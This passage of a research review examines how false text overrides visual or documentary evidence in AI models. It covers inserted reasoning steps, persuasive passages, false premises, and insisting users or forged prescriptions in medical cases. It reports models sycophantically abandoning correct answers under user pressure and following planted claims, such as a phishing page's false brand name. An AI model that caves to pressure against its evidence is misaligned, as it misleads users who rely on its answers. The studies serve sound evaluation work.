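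Their rule for picking out the important sentences is broad, though. It includes any sentence with a number or a word such as "line", "because" or "so". That covers nearly every sentence in a mathematical solution, so there may often have been too little other text to delete for a fair comparison.

In an earlier experiment, *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) removed the image at eight points in the reasoning instead of replacing it, and concluded that a model relies too heavily on its own text from about halfway through. With no image, nothing contradicts that text, so replacing the image is a harder test of whether the model looks at it.

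### Whether the announcement is artificial

A model might ignore "let me check the figure again" because someone else chose the words. VisualSwap tested ten other phrasings on four models. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of the original results, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 4.9 points. The paper's text gives a maximum standard deviation of 1.1, which doesn't match its table. The variation in the table is larger, but still small compared with the accuracy drops for the thinking models.

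They also looked for such remarks in the models' ordinary reasoning. Words such as "wait" appeared in 93% to 97% of the thinking variants' replies, and in 87% to 91% of the instruct variants' replies when those models were instructed to reflect. The researchers then swapped the image at the point where the model had written the remark itself, and used the standard method for replies without one.

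This made almost no difference for the thinking variants, whose accuracy went from 36.6% to 35.2% at 8B and from 34.1% to 35.3% at 235B. The instruct variants fell from 46.6% to 34.9% and from 61.3% to 53.1%. The earlier results suggest that accuracy should have risen, because a natural "wait" usually comes before the end of the reasoning, when there is less misleading text. But a model can write "wait" because it doubts its arithmetic, and then it has no particular reason to return to the image.

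The announcement itself may have no effect. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with "Let me continue the reasoning", the share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point in each of four Qwen3-VL models. They also tested the models without swapping the image, using ordinary benchmark questions the models had answered incorrectly. Asked to reflect, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking corrected 25.6% of its mistakes with its faulty reasoning still in place and 52.0% with the reasoning removed. The other three models also corrected fewer mistakes when they kept their reasoning, by 18 to 25 percentage points, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial mismatch between text and image.

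### When the user asks instead

In another version of the swap, the researchers ended the model's turn after the old reasoning and added a user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." They calculated the share of the loss recovered by dividing the gain from this request by the original drop.

| Model | Image alone | After its own announcement | After the user's request | Share of loss recovered |
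|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% | 94% |

To find out which part of the request mattered, the researchers inserted the markers of a user turn with no text between them. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points. They then added a warning to the model's own turn that the image's hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) did not match and that someone had to inspect the image again. This raised accuracy to 47.8% for the 235B thinking model and 43.3% for the 8B one, but added only about 2 points for the instruct variants. Random characters made all four models' output break down completely.

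The researchers conclude that a request works when it combines a new turn with meaningful words. They didn't test a user message with ordinary but irrelevant content, so it's unclear how much the request to look again contributes.

The thinking variants may also have recovered simply because the template that formats their conversations deleted the misleading reasoning. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to the company's language models, a block of thinking belongs only in the final round of a conversation, unless the model is calling tools in several steps. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template deletes earlier thinking once a new user message arrives. The VisualSwap researchers used the models' official templates, but their outline of the test shows the old reasoning still in place after the user's request. If the template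 did remove it, the thinking variants recovered largely because the misleading text was gone.

Neither guide covers Qwen3-VL, and the researchers may have worked around the template. Deletion also could not explain all of the recovery, because the instruct variants write no separate thinking block and still recovered 52% and 84% of their losses.

Fan and colleagues doubt that a new turn is enough, but their evidence is mixed. Their only direct comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the VisualSwap researchers hadn't tested with a user's request. A new user message raised the share of correct answers by 3 points, which is within the margin of error, and the share of old answers by 19 points. Fan and colleagues scored this comparison with simple matching rules. In a related test, those rules and the language model they used as their main judge gave different results on 26% of outputs.

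Elsewhere in the paper, the 16 models averaged 64% correct when a new user message repeated the question, against 14% when they continued in the same turn. Scores for the same model vary widely between experiments, and the researchers advise against comparing them across set-ups, so this is weaker support for the earlier result than it looks. The correct-answer rate alone can also mislead, because a wrong answer isn't always the old one. After the new user message, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old answer in only 7.0% of cases and the right one in 22.6%, so about 70% of its replies matched neither.

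The newer Qwen3.5 models, running without thinking, gave the right answer in 82% to 88% of cases after a new user message. Larger models also did better in every family that Fan and colleagues tested at several sizes. The full swap requires prefill, so there are no full-swap results for closed models. When a user made the request, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 86.1%, close to its 88.5% on the images alone, although the researchers had to substitute a summary for its hidden reasoning.

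### Attention to the image

The VisualSwap researchers looked for the cause in the models' attention weights. A model computes these weights many times in parallel in each layer, and each parallel calculation is called a head. The researchers' attention score for layer l at token t is

S(l, t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ A(l, h, t, v)

where H is the number of heads and A(l, h, t, v) is the weight that head h gives to visual token v. The score adds up the weights on all visual tokens and averages the sums over the heads. If a layer had two heads that gave the image 3% and 5% of their attention, its score would be 4%.

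In 100 cases, they compared the 100 tokens before the announcement or request with the 100 tokens after it. The table shows their figures averaged over the four middle layers they measured in each model. They don't state the unit, but the figures are probably percentages, since the weights add up to one.

| Model | Own announcement: before → after | User's request: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2.08 → 4.05 | 2.11 → 5.87 |
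| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2.33 → 4.22 | 1.62 → 5.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 1.03 → 1.86 | 0.99 → 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 0.95 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 1.96 |

Attention to the image rises about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own announcement that it will look. But the researchers go too far when they call the second increase negligible, because it is 70% to 95%.

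The amount of attention also explains less than it first seems to. In the 235B thinking model, attention reaches 1.96 after a user's request and 1.64 after an announcement, a difference of about a fifth, while accuracy is 85.4% after the request and 34.1% after the announcement. Part of the larger rise in attention after a request comes from a lower starting point. The thinking variants' "before" scores differ between the two versions of the test, although the text up to that point should be the same, and the researchers don't explain why. The instruct variants' scores nearly match. For the thinking models, the two versions may have differed in more than the request, which would happen if the template deleted the old thinking.

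A more direct test is to change the attention and measure the effect on the answers. While the 8B models continued after the swap, the researchers doubled the attention weights on the visual tokens in every layer and head. The thinking variant gained 18.2 points, reaching 54.8%, and the instruct variant gained 7.9, reaching 54.5%. They recovered 46% and 35% of the points they had lost from the swap. Attention to the image therefore has a causal effect on the answer. The thinking variant still lost more than the instruct variant, but the gap between their losses shrank from 16.9 points to 6.6.

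Doubling should raise the thinking variant's score from about 4 to nearly 8, though this estimate is rough because a change in one layer affects the next. After a user's request the score was only 5.2, yet the request restored more accuracy. This suggests that a request changes how the model uses the old reasoning as well as how much weight it gives the image. The researchers didn't report whether doubling helps or harms accuracy when there is no swap.

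### Control or capability

The researchers conclude that the models fail at control but that their capability is intact. They have good evidence that the models can read the image, since the models answer most questions about the second image correctly when they receive it alone, and accuracy largely returns when a user asks them to look again. It is less clear that the models can check a written argument against a picture equally well, because that is a different skill from answering a question about the picture.

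When Fan and colleagues blocked all access to the old reasoning during a new reply, the rate at which five Qwen models gave the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. Correct answers rose only from 35.3% to 53.6%, even though each model had solved every one of these questions without the old reasoning. The 256-token limit probably lowered this figure, but the result doesn't show that blocking the old reasoning fully restores the models' ability to answer correctly.

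The strongest evidence for a failure of control comes from a much easier version of VisualSwap, in which the second picture was unrelated to the first or to the question. The model only had to point out the change and withdraw or revise its answer. The 235B thinking model did so 98.3% of the time after a user's request, but 35.6% of the time after announcing on its own that it would check the figure. Otherwise, it kept describing the picture that had been replaced.

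## The same test on text-only models

The failures in the video study and in VisualSwap may come from how the models handle images, or from how any language model continues its own text. Inserting false steps into the reasoning of text-only models helps separate these two explanations.

### One altered step in a long chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well such models recover, using nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason at length. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They cut off each model's own correct reasoning after roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, altered it there, and let the model continue.

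The researchers altered the reasoning in seven ways. Three could mislead the model: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about something unrelated. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other two, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far, should have been harmless.

One problem asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N is 64. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the relation in the question.

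Each model continued every altered chain eight times. The main score is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight answers were correct, which is a fairly lenient standard. Most scores were close to 100%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. On the mathematics problems, models scored about as well after a false step as after a correct step from another model, so some of the small model's failures were probably ordinary unreliability.

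The researchers also had one model continue another's altered reasoning from the 30% point, and found that recovery depended mostly on the model that continued. QwQ-32B scored 97.1% on beginnings written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model scored only 67.1% on beginnings written by QwQ-32B.

### Doubt, style and extra reasoning

In ordinary reasoning, the models expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences. That share jumped after noise or a false step, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed most of the hedging, leaving doubt in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same assertive style. It also reduced accuracy the most consistently of all the alterations, even though the content stayed the same.

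Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. The paraphrase result fits that conclusion, but paraphrasing rewrote the whole chain while the other alterations changed one step, so something else about the rewriting may have caused the harm. The researchers tested the role of doubt more directly on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after the alteration. After a wrong step, this raised the score by less than one point, as there was little left to recover. After an unrelated opening at the 10% point, it raised the score by 20.5 points on average. Those openings must therefore have left the models short of a majority on at least a fifth of the problems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they recover from everything.

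Recovery also took extra reasoning. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than they had originally. A Wikipedia paragraph added 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times its usual amount after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so the extra length probably has little to do with errors.

### False sums in short solutions

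Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, used easier problems and found much larger losses. They gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and had the models complete them. The steps were either correct or corrupted, and they tested each kind of corruption on 100 problems.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend, and gives away half of the total. The corrupted solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash called a false sum a typo, recalculated it and answered correctly.

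The table shows the effect of a false sum on the eight models whose developers have published their size.

| Model | Parameters | Correct after true steps | Correct after a false sum | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% | 29 |
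| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% | 8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 billion | 98% | 92% | 6 |

Size clearly helps between 8 and 109 billion parameters, but not beyond that. (Aravindan and Kejriwal fit a line through all 13 models, for which they had to guess the sizes of the closed ones.)

The other corruptions had smaller effects. Switching units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered scores by 8.6 points on average, though some questions don't specify the answer's unit. The drop was 2.8 points for a false remark attributed to the problem's author, 2.2 for missing steps, and 0.4 for irrelevant additions.

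These drops are measured against accuracy when the model received correct first steps, rather than only the question. A small model may therefore lose accuracy partly because it no longer has the help of correct steps, so the drops are not override rates.

### Why the two studies differ

Training probably explains part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 61% of problems after a false sum. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same size and from the same family but was trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% at the 30% point in von Recum and colleagues' test. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide. The tasks also differ. A GSM8K solution has only a few steps, so only one more calculation may follow a false sum, while a long chain gives a model many chances to notice a mistake.

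Where the false reasoning is inserted also matters. Von Recum and colleagues left most of the model's earlier, correct reasoning in place, and the tendency to continue from earlier text may have favoured the right answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, instead started the reasoning of several of the same R1-Distill models with an entire false chain, including its wrong answer. They also tried chains that solved a slightly different question or an unrelated one. Accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a false chain raised accuracy, but only to about half its normal level at best.

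*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes a related experiment in which a model almost always answered one problem incorrectly, even after the researchers put the correct solution into its reasoning. So when a model does not follow an inserted step, it has not necessarily checked that step.

The models' replies in *Fragile Thoughts* mention "the partial solution" as something they had received, so it was probably in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows that this should have made the errors easier to correct. Tsui gave 14 models, none of them trained to reason at length, the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own turn.

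Tsui measures this gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in one case and 28% in the other, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 models, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. These models could do the calculations but often didn't start them. The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. When those mistakes were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

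### Recomputing a sum and looking up a fact

One explanation for the contrast with images is that a text-only model can correct "42 + 14 = 54" by recomputing, because the statement contains everything needed to refute it. If a model's reasoning says that a person picked up a laptop when it was a book, writing more text will not correct the error unless the model consults the video.

If this is right, training a model to reason at length should help more with text than with images. Some evidence supports this. Von Recum and colleagues compared two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B on finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. The thinking variant succeeded in 76.8% of logical deduction tasks and the instruct variant in 57.2%. On sorting words the figures were 50.8% and 2.8%, and on arithmetic both variants scored about 76%. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* found that thinking variants lost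 more accuracy than instruct ones when images were swapped.

Other results fit less well. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models recover from their own reasoning failures. Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as instruct models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, including VisualPuzzles, a set of puzzles with images. Instruct models recovered more often on LogiQA2, where the text contains everything a model needs.

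### When a document contradicts the reasoning

A fact in a document is a better test because it is written in words but a model can't calculate it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, used questions that require combining facts from several passages. They made a second version of the passages by replacing the answer throughout, for example changing the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. After a model had reasoned from one version, they swapped in the other, kept the reasoning, closed the reasoning block and had the model give a short answer.

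All six models followed the old reasoning in 66% to 87% of conflicts. Size helped only modestly. On the pairs from HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, that all four Qwen3 models shared, the share of answers that followed the current passage rose from 8.7% at 4 billion parameters to 21.4% at 32 billion. So inserted reasoning can override written evidence as well as images.

Li and colleagues then tried other ways of getting an answer from the same reasoning and passages. In a separate call with thinking turned off, they sent the model a new user message containing the question, the old reasoning and the current passage, in that order.

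| Model (HotpotQA) | Followed the passage when continuing | Followed the passage in a separate call |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% |

Much of this gain came from the order of the texts. When the researchers put the old reasoning after the passage in the separate call, the share fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, but only 7.2 for gpt-oss-20b. In VisualSwap, the image also comes before the old reasoning, so order may explain part of the apparent weakness with images.

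Instructing Qwen3-14B to check the reasoning against the passage did not help: 12.9% of its answers followed the passage, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. Letting the model reason afresh raised the share to 86.6%, close to the 90.2% when it first reasoned from the same passages. The researchers had also warned it that the old notes might be outdated, so the new reasoning may not account for the whole increase. Still, this suggests a narrower version of the recomputation explanation, in which written evidence helps mainly when the model derives its answer again, which models that had to answer at once could not do.

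Models sometimes fail to use a correction even when they have room to reason about it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed mathematics and programming problems while models were working on them. For example, one problem allowed scores from 0 to y, and an update inserted into the model's reasoning corrected the range to 1 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. In about 80% of the errors, the model had doubted the update and kept to its earlier approach. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the update was verified, fixed this on the two easier mathematics sets.

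This counts against the recomputation explanation, but not decisively. The original wording of the problem was still in the context, so a model that rejected the update had written support for the old answer. In VisualSwap, the old image is gone, and only the model's own text supports the old answer.

Neither study used tool output. A search result normally arrives after a model has begun to reason, so it would have the advantage of coming last. But Wu and colleagues' updates also came after the reasoning and often failed to change the answer.

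A stricter test of the recomputation explanation would give one vision-language model the same numbers in a chart and in a text table. Suppose the values are 5 and 8. The experimenter could insert either a false reading ("the second value is 6") or a false sum ("5 + 8 = 15"), then let the model continue for the same length in each case. If recomputation explains the contrast, the model should correct the false sum about equally often in both formats, but correct the false reading less often with the chart. If it failed to correct the false reading just as often with the table, the difficulty would be in going back to any earlier evidence, written or visual. If the model read both values correctly but failed to correct the false sum more often with the chart, the ability to recompute could not explain the difference.

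## Hints, captions and confident claims

False text can override an image even when it isn't part of the model's own reasoning. In Apple's tests, a wrong caption in the user's message harmed one model more than a wrong step in its reasoning did. But many captions, medical notes and confident remarks are true, and a model that ignored all hints would lose useful information. A good test therefore has to show whether a model weighs a hint against the image, and most tests show this only partly.

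### Image, text or neither

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a true description that was enough to answer it without the image, and a false one that led to a wrong answer. The third text was an unrelated Wikipedia passage. A sentence before each text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

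Each model answered every question from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. The researchers kept only the questions where the first two answers differed, and calculated three shares:

p_image = share of answers from both sources that match the image-only answer

p_text = share that match the text-only answer

p_other = share that match neither

The text preference ratio is p_text / (p_text + p_image).

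In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with false text. On 20 of them, it gives the same wrong answer from the image alone and from the text alone, so those questions don't count. On the other 80, when the model has both, it gives the image answer 32 times (40%), the text answer 40 times (50%) and something else 8 times (10%). The text preference ratio is 50 / (50 + 40), or 56%.

The ratio doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it is not an override rate. Suppose the model had read the image correctly on 64 of the 80 questions, then switched to the text's answer on 30 of those and to another wrong answer on 4. Its override rate would be 34 / 64, or 53%.

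The table gives results for false text on VQAv2, the set of everyday photographs. The models date from around 2024.

| Model | Correct, image alone | Correct, with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
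| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The ratio misses errors that occur when the text confuses a model without persuading it. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in at most 29% of conflicts, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, so part of the loss must have come from answers that matched neither source.

The ratio also varied with the kind of image. Claude Sonnet's was 3% for documents and 29% for mathematical figures, while GPT-4o's was 18% and 49%. For web pages, models had to identify a brand from a screenshot and the page's code, and a phishing site can plant a false name in the code. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the planted name in under 1% of cases where it conflicted with the screenshot, but the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87% to 41%.

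Following a true description is usually right, so a high ratio is not a fault in itself. It is more informative to compare how often a model follows true text and false text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true text in 86.3% of conflicts and false text in 85.5%, so the text's truth made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text more often than true text (29% against 13%).

Deng and colleagues then examined what affects how much models follow the text. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed false text less, though the 34-billion-parameter version still did so in two thirds of conflicts. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Passages that resembled the question had more influence than unrelated ones, even when they didn't help to answer it. In another model, Phi-3.5, the text had more influence when it came before the image. Li,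 Shi and Li found the opposite with documents, where later text had more influence, so recency alone can't explain why models follow text over images.

Models also tended to follow the text when they were sure of the answer they gave from the text alone and unsure of the one they gave from the image alone. They tended to follow the image when the reverse was true. So these models weigh the two sources to some extent, but they can still give the text far too much weight.

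### Persuasive passages

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested passages written to persuade, rather than descriptions that simply state something false. To build their dataset, ConText-VQA, they took 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, so the share of answers that become wrong once a passage is added is close to a true override rate.

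For each question, the researchers chose the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro argue for it in four ways, and human reviewers sent back ambiguous passages. In one photograph, the highest bird is in flight, and Gemini argued that it is sitting. The repetition passage only repeats this claim. The logical one cites supposedly folded wings and a lack of motion blur. The credibility passage is written in the voice of a data scientist with expertise in image processing, and the emotional one describes calm and tranquility. All the models answered with thinking turned off.

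The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model lost after one passage.

| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18% | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 24% | 55% | 41% | 21% |
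| Average of all 11 | 49% | 57% | 49% | 39% |

Overall, one passage overturned about 48% of the answers. Logical appeals worked best on average, but not on every model. The researchers conclude that repetition mainly sways proprietary models, which fits GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repetition may sway capable models because, unlike a passage about folded wings, it gives them nothing to check against the picture.

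The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of authority alone. In the bird example, the credibility passage also mentions folded wings, so it adds a claimed expert to much the same argument. If anything, the credential made the passages less effective.

The researchers kept arguing for up to four rounds, continuing only with questions that a model still answered correctly. Most of the switches to wrong answers happened in the first round. After the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had 79% of its answers right and GPT-4o mini 12%. Models also became less confident in the correct answers they kept. For InternVL3-8B, the share of these answers with more than 99% confidence fell from 85% to 39%.

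### Questions that assume something false

A question can also hint at something without stating it. Asking whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of a picture assumes that the picture contains a magazine. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from such questions about 258 photographs. For each photograph, it pairs a visible object with a similar-looking absent one, such as a newspaper with a magazine.

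The researchers asked four questions about every photograph. The first two were whether the real object was present and whether the lookalike was. In the other two, they asked where an absent object was, once using an ordinary object and once using the lookalike. The right response to these was to say that the object wasn't there. The averages below, calculated from the published results, cover the five models they tested both with and without reasoning.

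| Question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the lookalike there? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is the ordinary absent object? | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is the lookalike? | 60.9% | 40.2% |

The drop from 60.93% to 40.16% in the last row measures the effect of reasoning, because the question assumes the absent object in both cases. Comparing the last row with the second shows the effect of the false assumption, which lowered accuracy by 18 points without reasoning and 41 points with it. Reasoning made the models much more likely to go along with a question that assumed there was a magazine, though it did not make them worse at noticing that there wasn't one. Across all ten models in the study, the false assumption lowered average accuracy without reasoning from 76.0% to 45.2%.

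In the two Qwen3-VL pairs, the model "with reasoning" is a separately trained thinking variant, so training may account for part of the difference. This caveat does not apply to Qwen3.5-Plus, which fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. ByteDance's Seed models did not improve steadily when given more or less room to reason.

In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the last question, the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. One reasoning trace shows how this can happen. Asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus noted in its reasoning that there was no license plate. It then considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for one, and answered "right".

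That answer is wrong, but guessing what a person means is often helpful. Someone who asks where the magazine is may well want to know where the newspaper is, and a good reply would correct the word and give the location. Seed-2.0-Lite often replied in roughly this way. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different grading model, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, largely because the second grader was stricter about these mixed replies.

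### Users who insist

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt what a user asserts despite having better evidence against it. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured it in five reasoning models, using clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, adding a wrong answer from the user.

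A flat statement of the wrong answer changed the most answers, 58% on average. Claimed authority changed 45%, an appeal to what other people think 40%, the user's stated belief 30%, and strong personal conviction 24%, though the order of the weaker forms was less stable under rewording. Phrases such as "I believe" mark a claim as an opinion, but a model may take a flat statement as information that comes with the question. This would also fit the results for false assumptions.

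Islam and colleagues also tested whether the user's claim changes the answer by changing the model's reasoning. For questions on which a model had switched to a wrong answer under all five kinds of pressure, they replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written earlier, and left the image and the user's claim in place. This restored the correct answer in 79% of cases for mathematical figures but only 31% for pathology images, so on pathology images the claim often changed the answer even when the reasoning was correct.

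Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, combined user pressure with a forged document. They asked four open models with at most 8 billion parameters 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user contradicted it for up to ten turns. In one script the user simply insisted, and in another the user cited a radiologist and then a hospital review board. Half of the conversations included an image of a made-up prescription that listed the wrong answer as the diagnosis.

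The models gave up 80% of their correct answers. The forged prescription raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 46% to 90% when the user was insistent, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 78% to 51% when the user cited specialists. Even when a model dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer at first, it ended with the wrong one in 40% of 915 such conversations.

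The researchers suggest that the forgery makes Qwen3-VL-8B look at the image again. They point to questions the model first answered wrongly. The user agreed with those answers, and the model often switched to the correct one, more often with the prescription. But the user is wrong in every conversation and each question has only two answers, so a model that had merely become suspicious of the user could give the opposite answer and be right without looking at the scan.

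### False notes beside chest X-rays

*MC-CXR*, a test by Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), is closer to ordinary medical work, because radiologists normally read a scan together with the patient's history. It uses 240 chest X-rays for which a radiologist confirmed either no finding or one main finding, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose from 12 labels with little or no reasoning.

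The text accompanying each X-ray was the reason for the examination, an earlier report, or a preliminary note on the current scan, and each kind had a true and a false version. The radiologist made the false versions by changing the text to suggest another plausible finding while keeping details such as location and severity. Lee and colleagues also tried misleading images, either an X-ray of another patient or an arrow pointing to the wrong place. They counted how many initially correct answers became wrong, and how many of those errors matched the finding the hint suggested.

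| False hint | Correct answers that became wrong | Of these, matching the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier report | 61% | 65% |
| Reason for examination | 46% | 64% |
| Misplaced arrow | 62% | 17% |
| Another patient's X-ray | 36% | 18% |

False text and false images both made models change their answers, but only the text reliably led them to a particular wrong answer. Part of the difference may come from how clearly each hint indicated its finding, since the researchers did not check how well models could recognise that finding from the other patient's X-ray alone.

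The more serious problem is that the models could barely read the X-rays. Given only the image, they were right 24% of the time on average, and the best model was right 36% of the time. Random guessing among the 12 labels would be right 8% of the time, so some of the correct answers that false notes overturned must have been lucky guesses. With true notes, average accuracy rose to 66%. A model that is right a quarter of the time should follow a doctor's note unless such notes are usually wrong.

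The same problem affects *EchoBench*, an earlier test by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the wrong answer suggested by a patient, student or physician in 46% of cases. That figure includes questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway, so it is not an override rate. Without any hint, the model was right on only 57% of questions. The researchers also kept only the prompts that had swayed models in preliminary trials.

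### When it is reasonable to follow the text

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which GPT-5 had to decide whether chest X-rays were normal. It was right in 83% of cases with the image and the patient's clinical text, 83% with the text alone, and 67% with the image alone. When the researchers substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18%.

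If errors from the text and errors from the image are independent, the text is right and the image reading wrong in 0.83 × 0.33 = 27% of ordinary cases, and the reverse holds in 0.17 × 0.67 = 11%. When the two disagree, the text is therefore right 27 / (27 + 11) = 71% of the time. If GPT-5 had no other information about a case, following the text would be the better choice.

But a model usually has more information than that, because some images are much clearer than others. GPT-5 seems not to have used this information. With the opposite patient's text, it scored almost exactly what a model that ignored the image would score, about 17%, and adding the image to the true text did not improve its accuracy. The problem is that it apparently relied on the text equally in every case, however clear the image was.

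Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make a related argument from text-only questions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They describe sycophancy as an excess of a useful ability to revise answers when new information arrives. The four models they tested, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families, followed a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. When a user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. It made little difference whether the user would see the reply, which is hard to explain if the models were mainly seeking approval.

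Making a model harder to mislead can also make it harder to correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the true ones from reliable sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed out 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophantic answers. This also made the models less likely to accept true corrections from reliable sources.

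Filtering hints before the model answers has the same problem. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes removing social cues that are not evidence. But the opinion of a radiologist who has examined the scan is both social pressure and evidence.

### Testing with true and false hints

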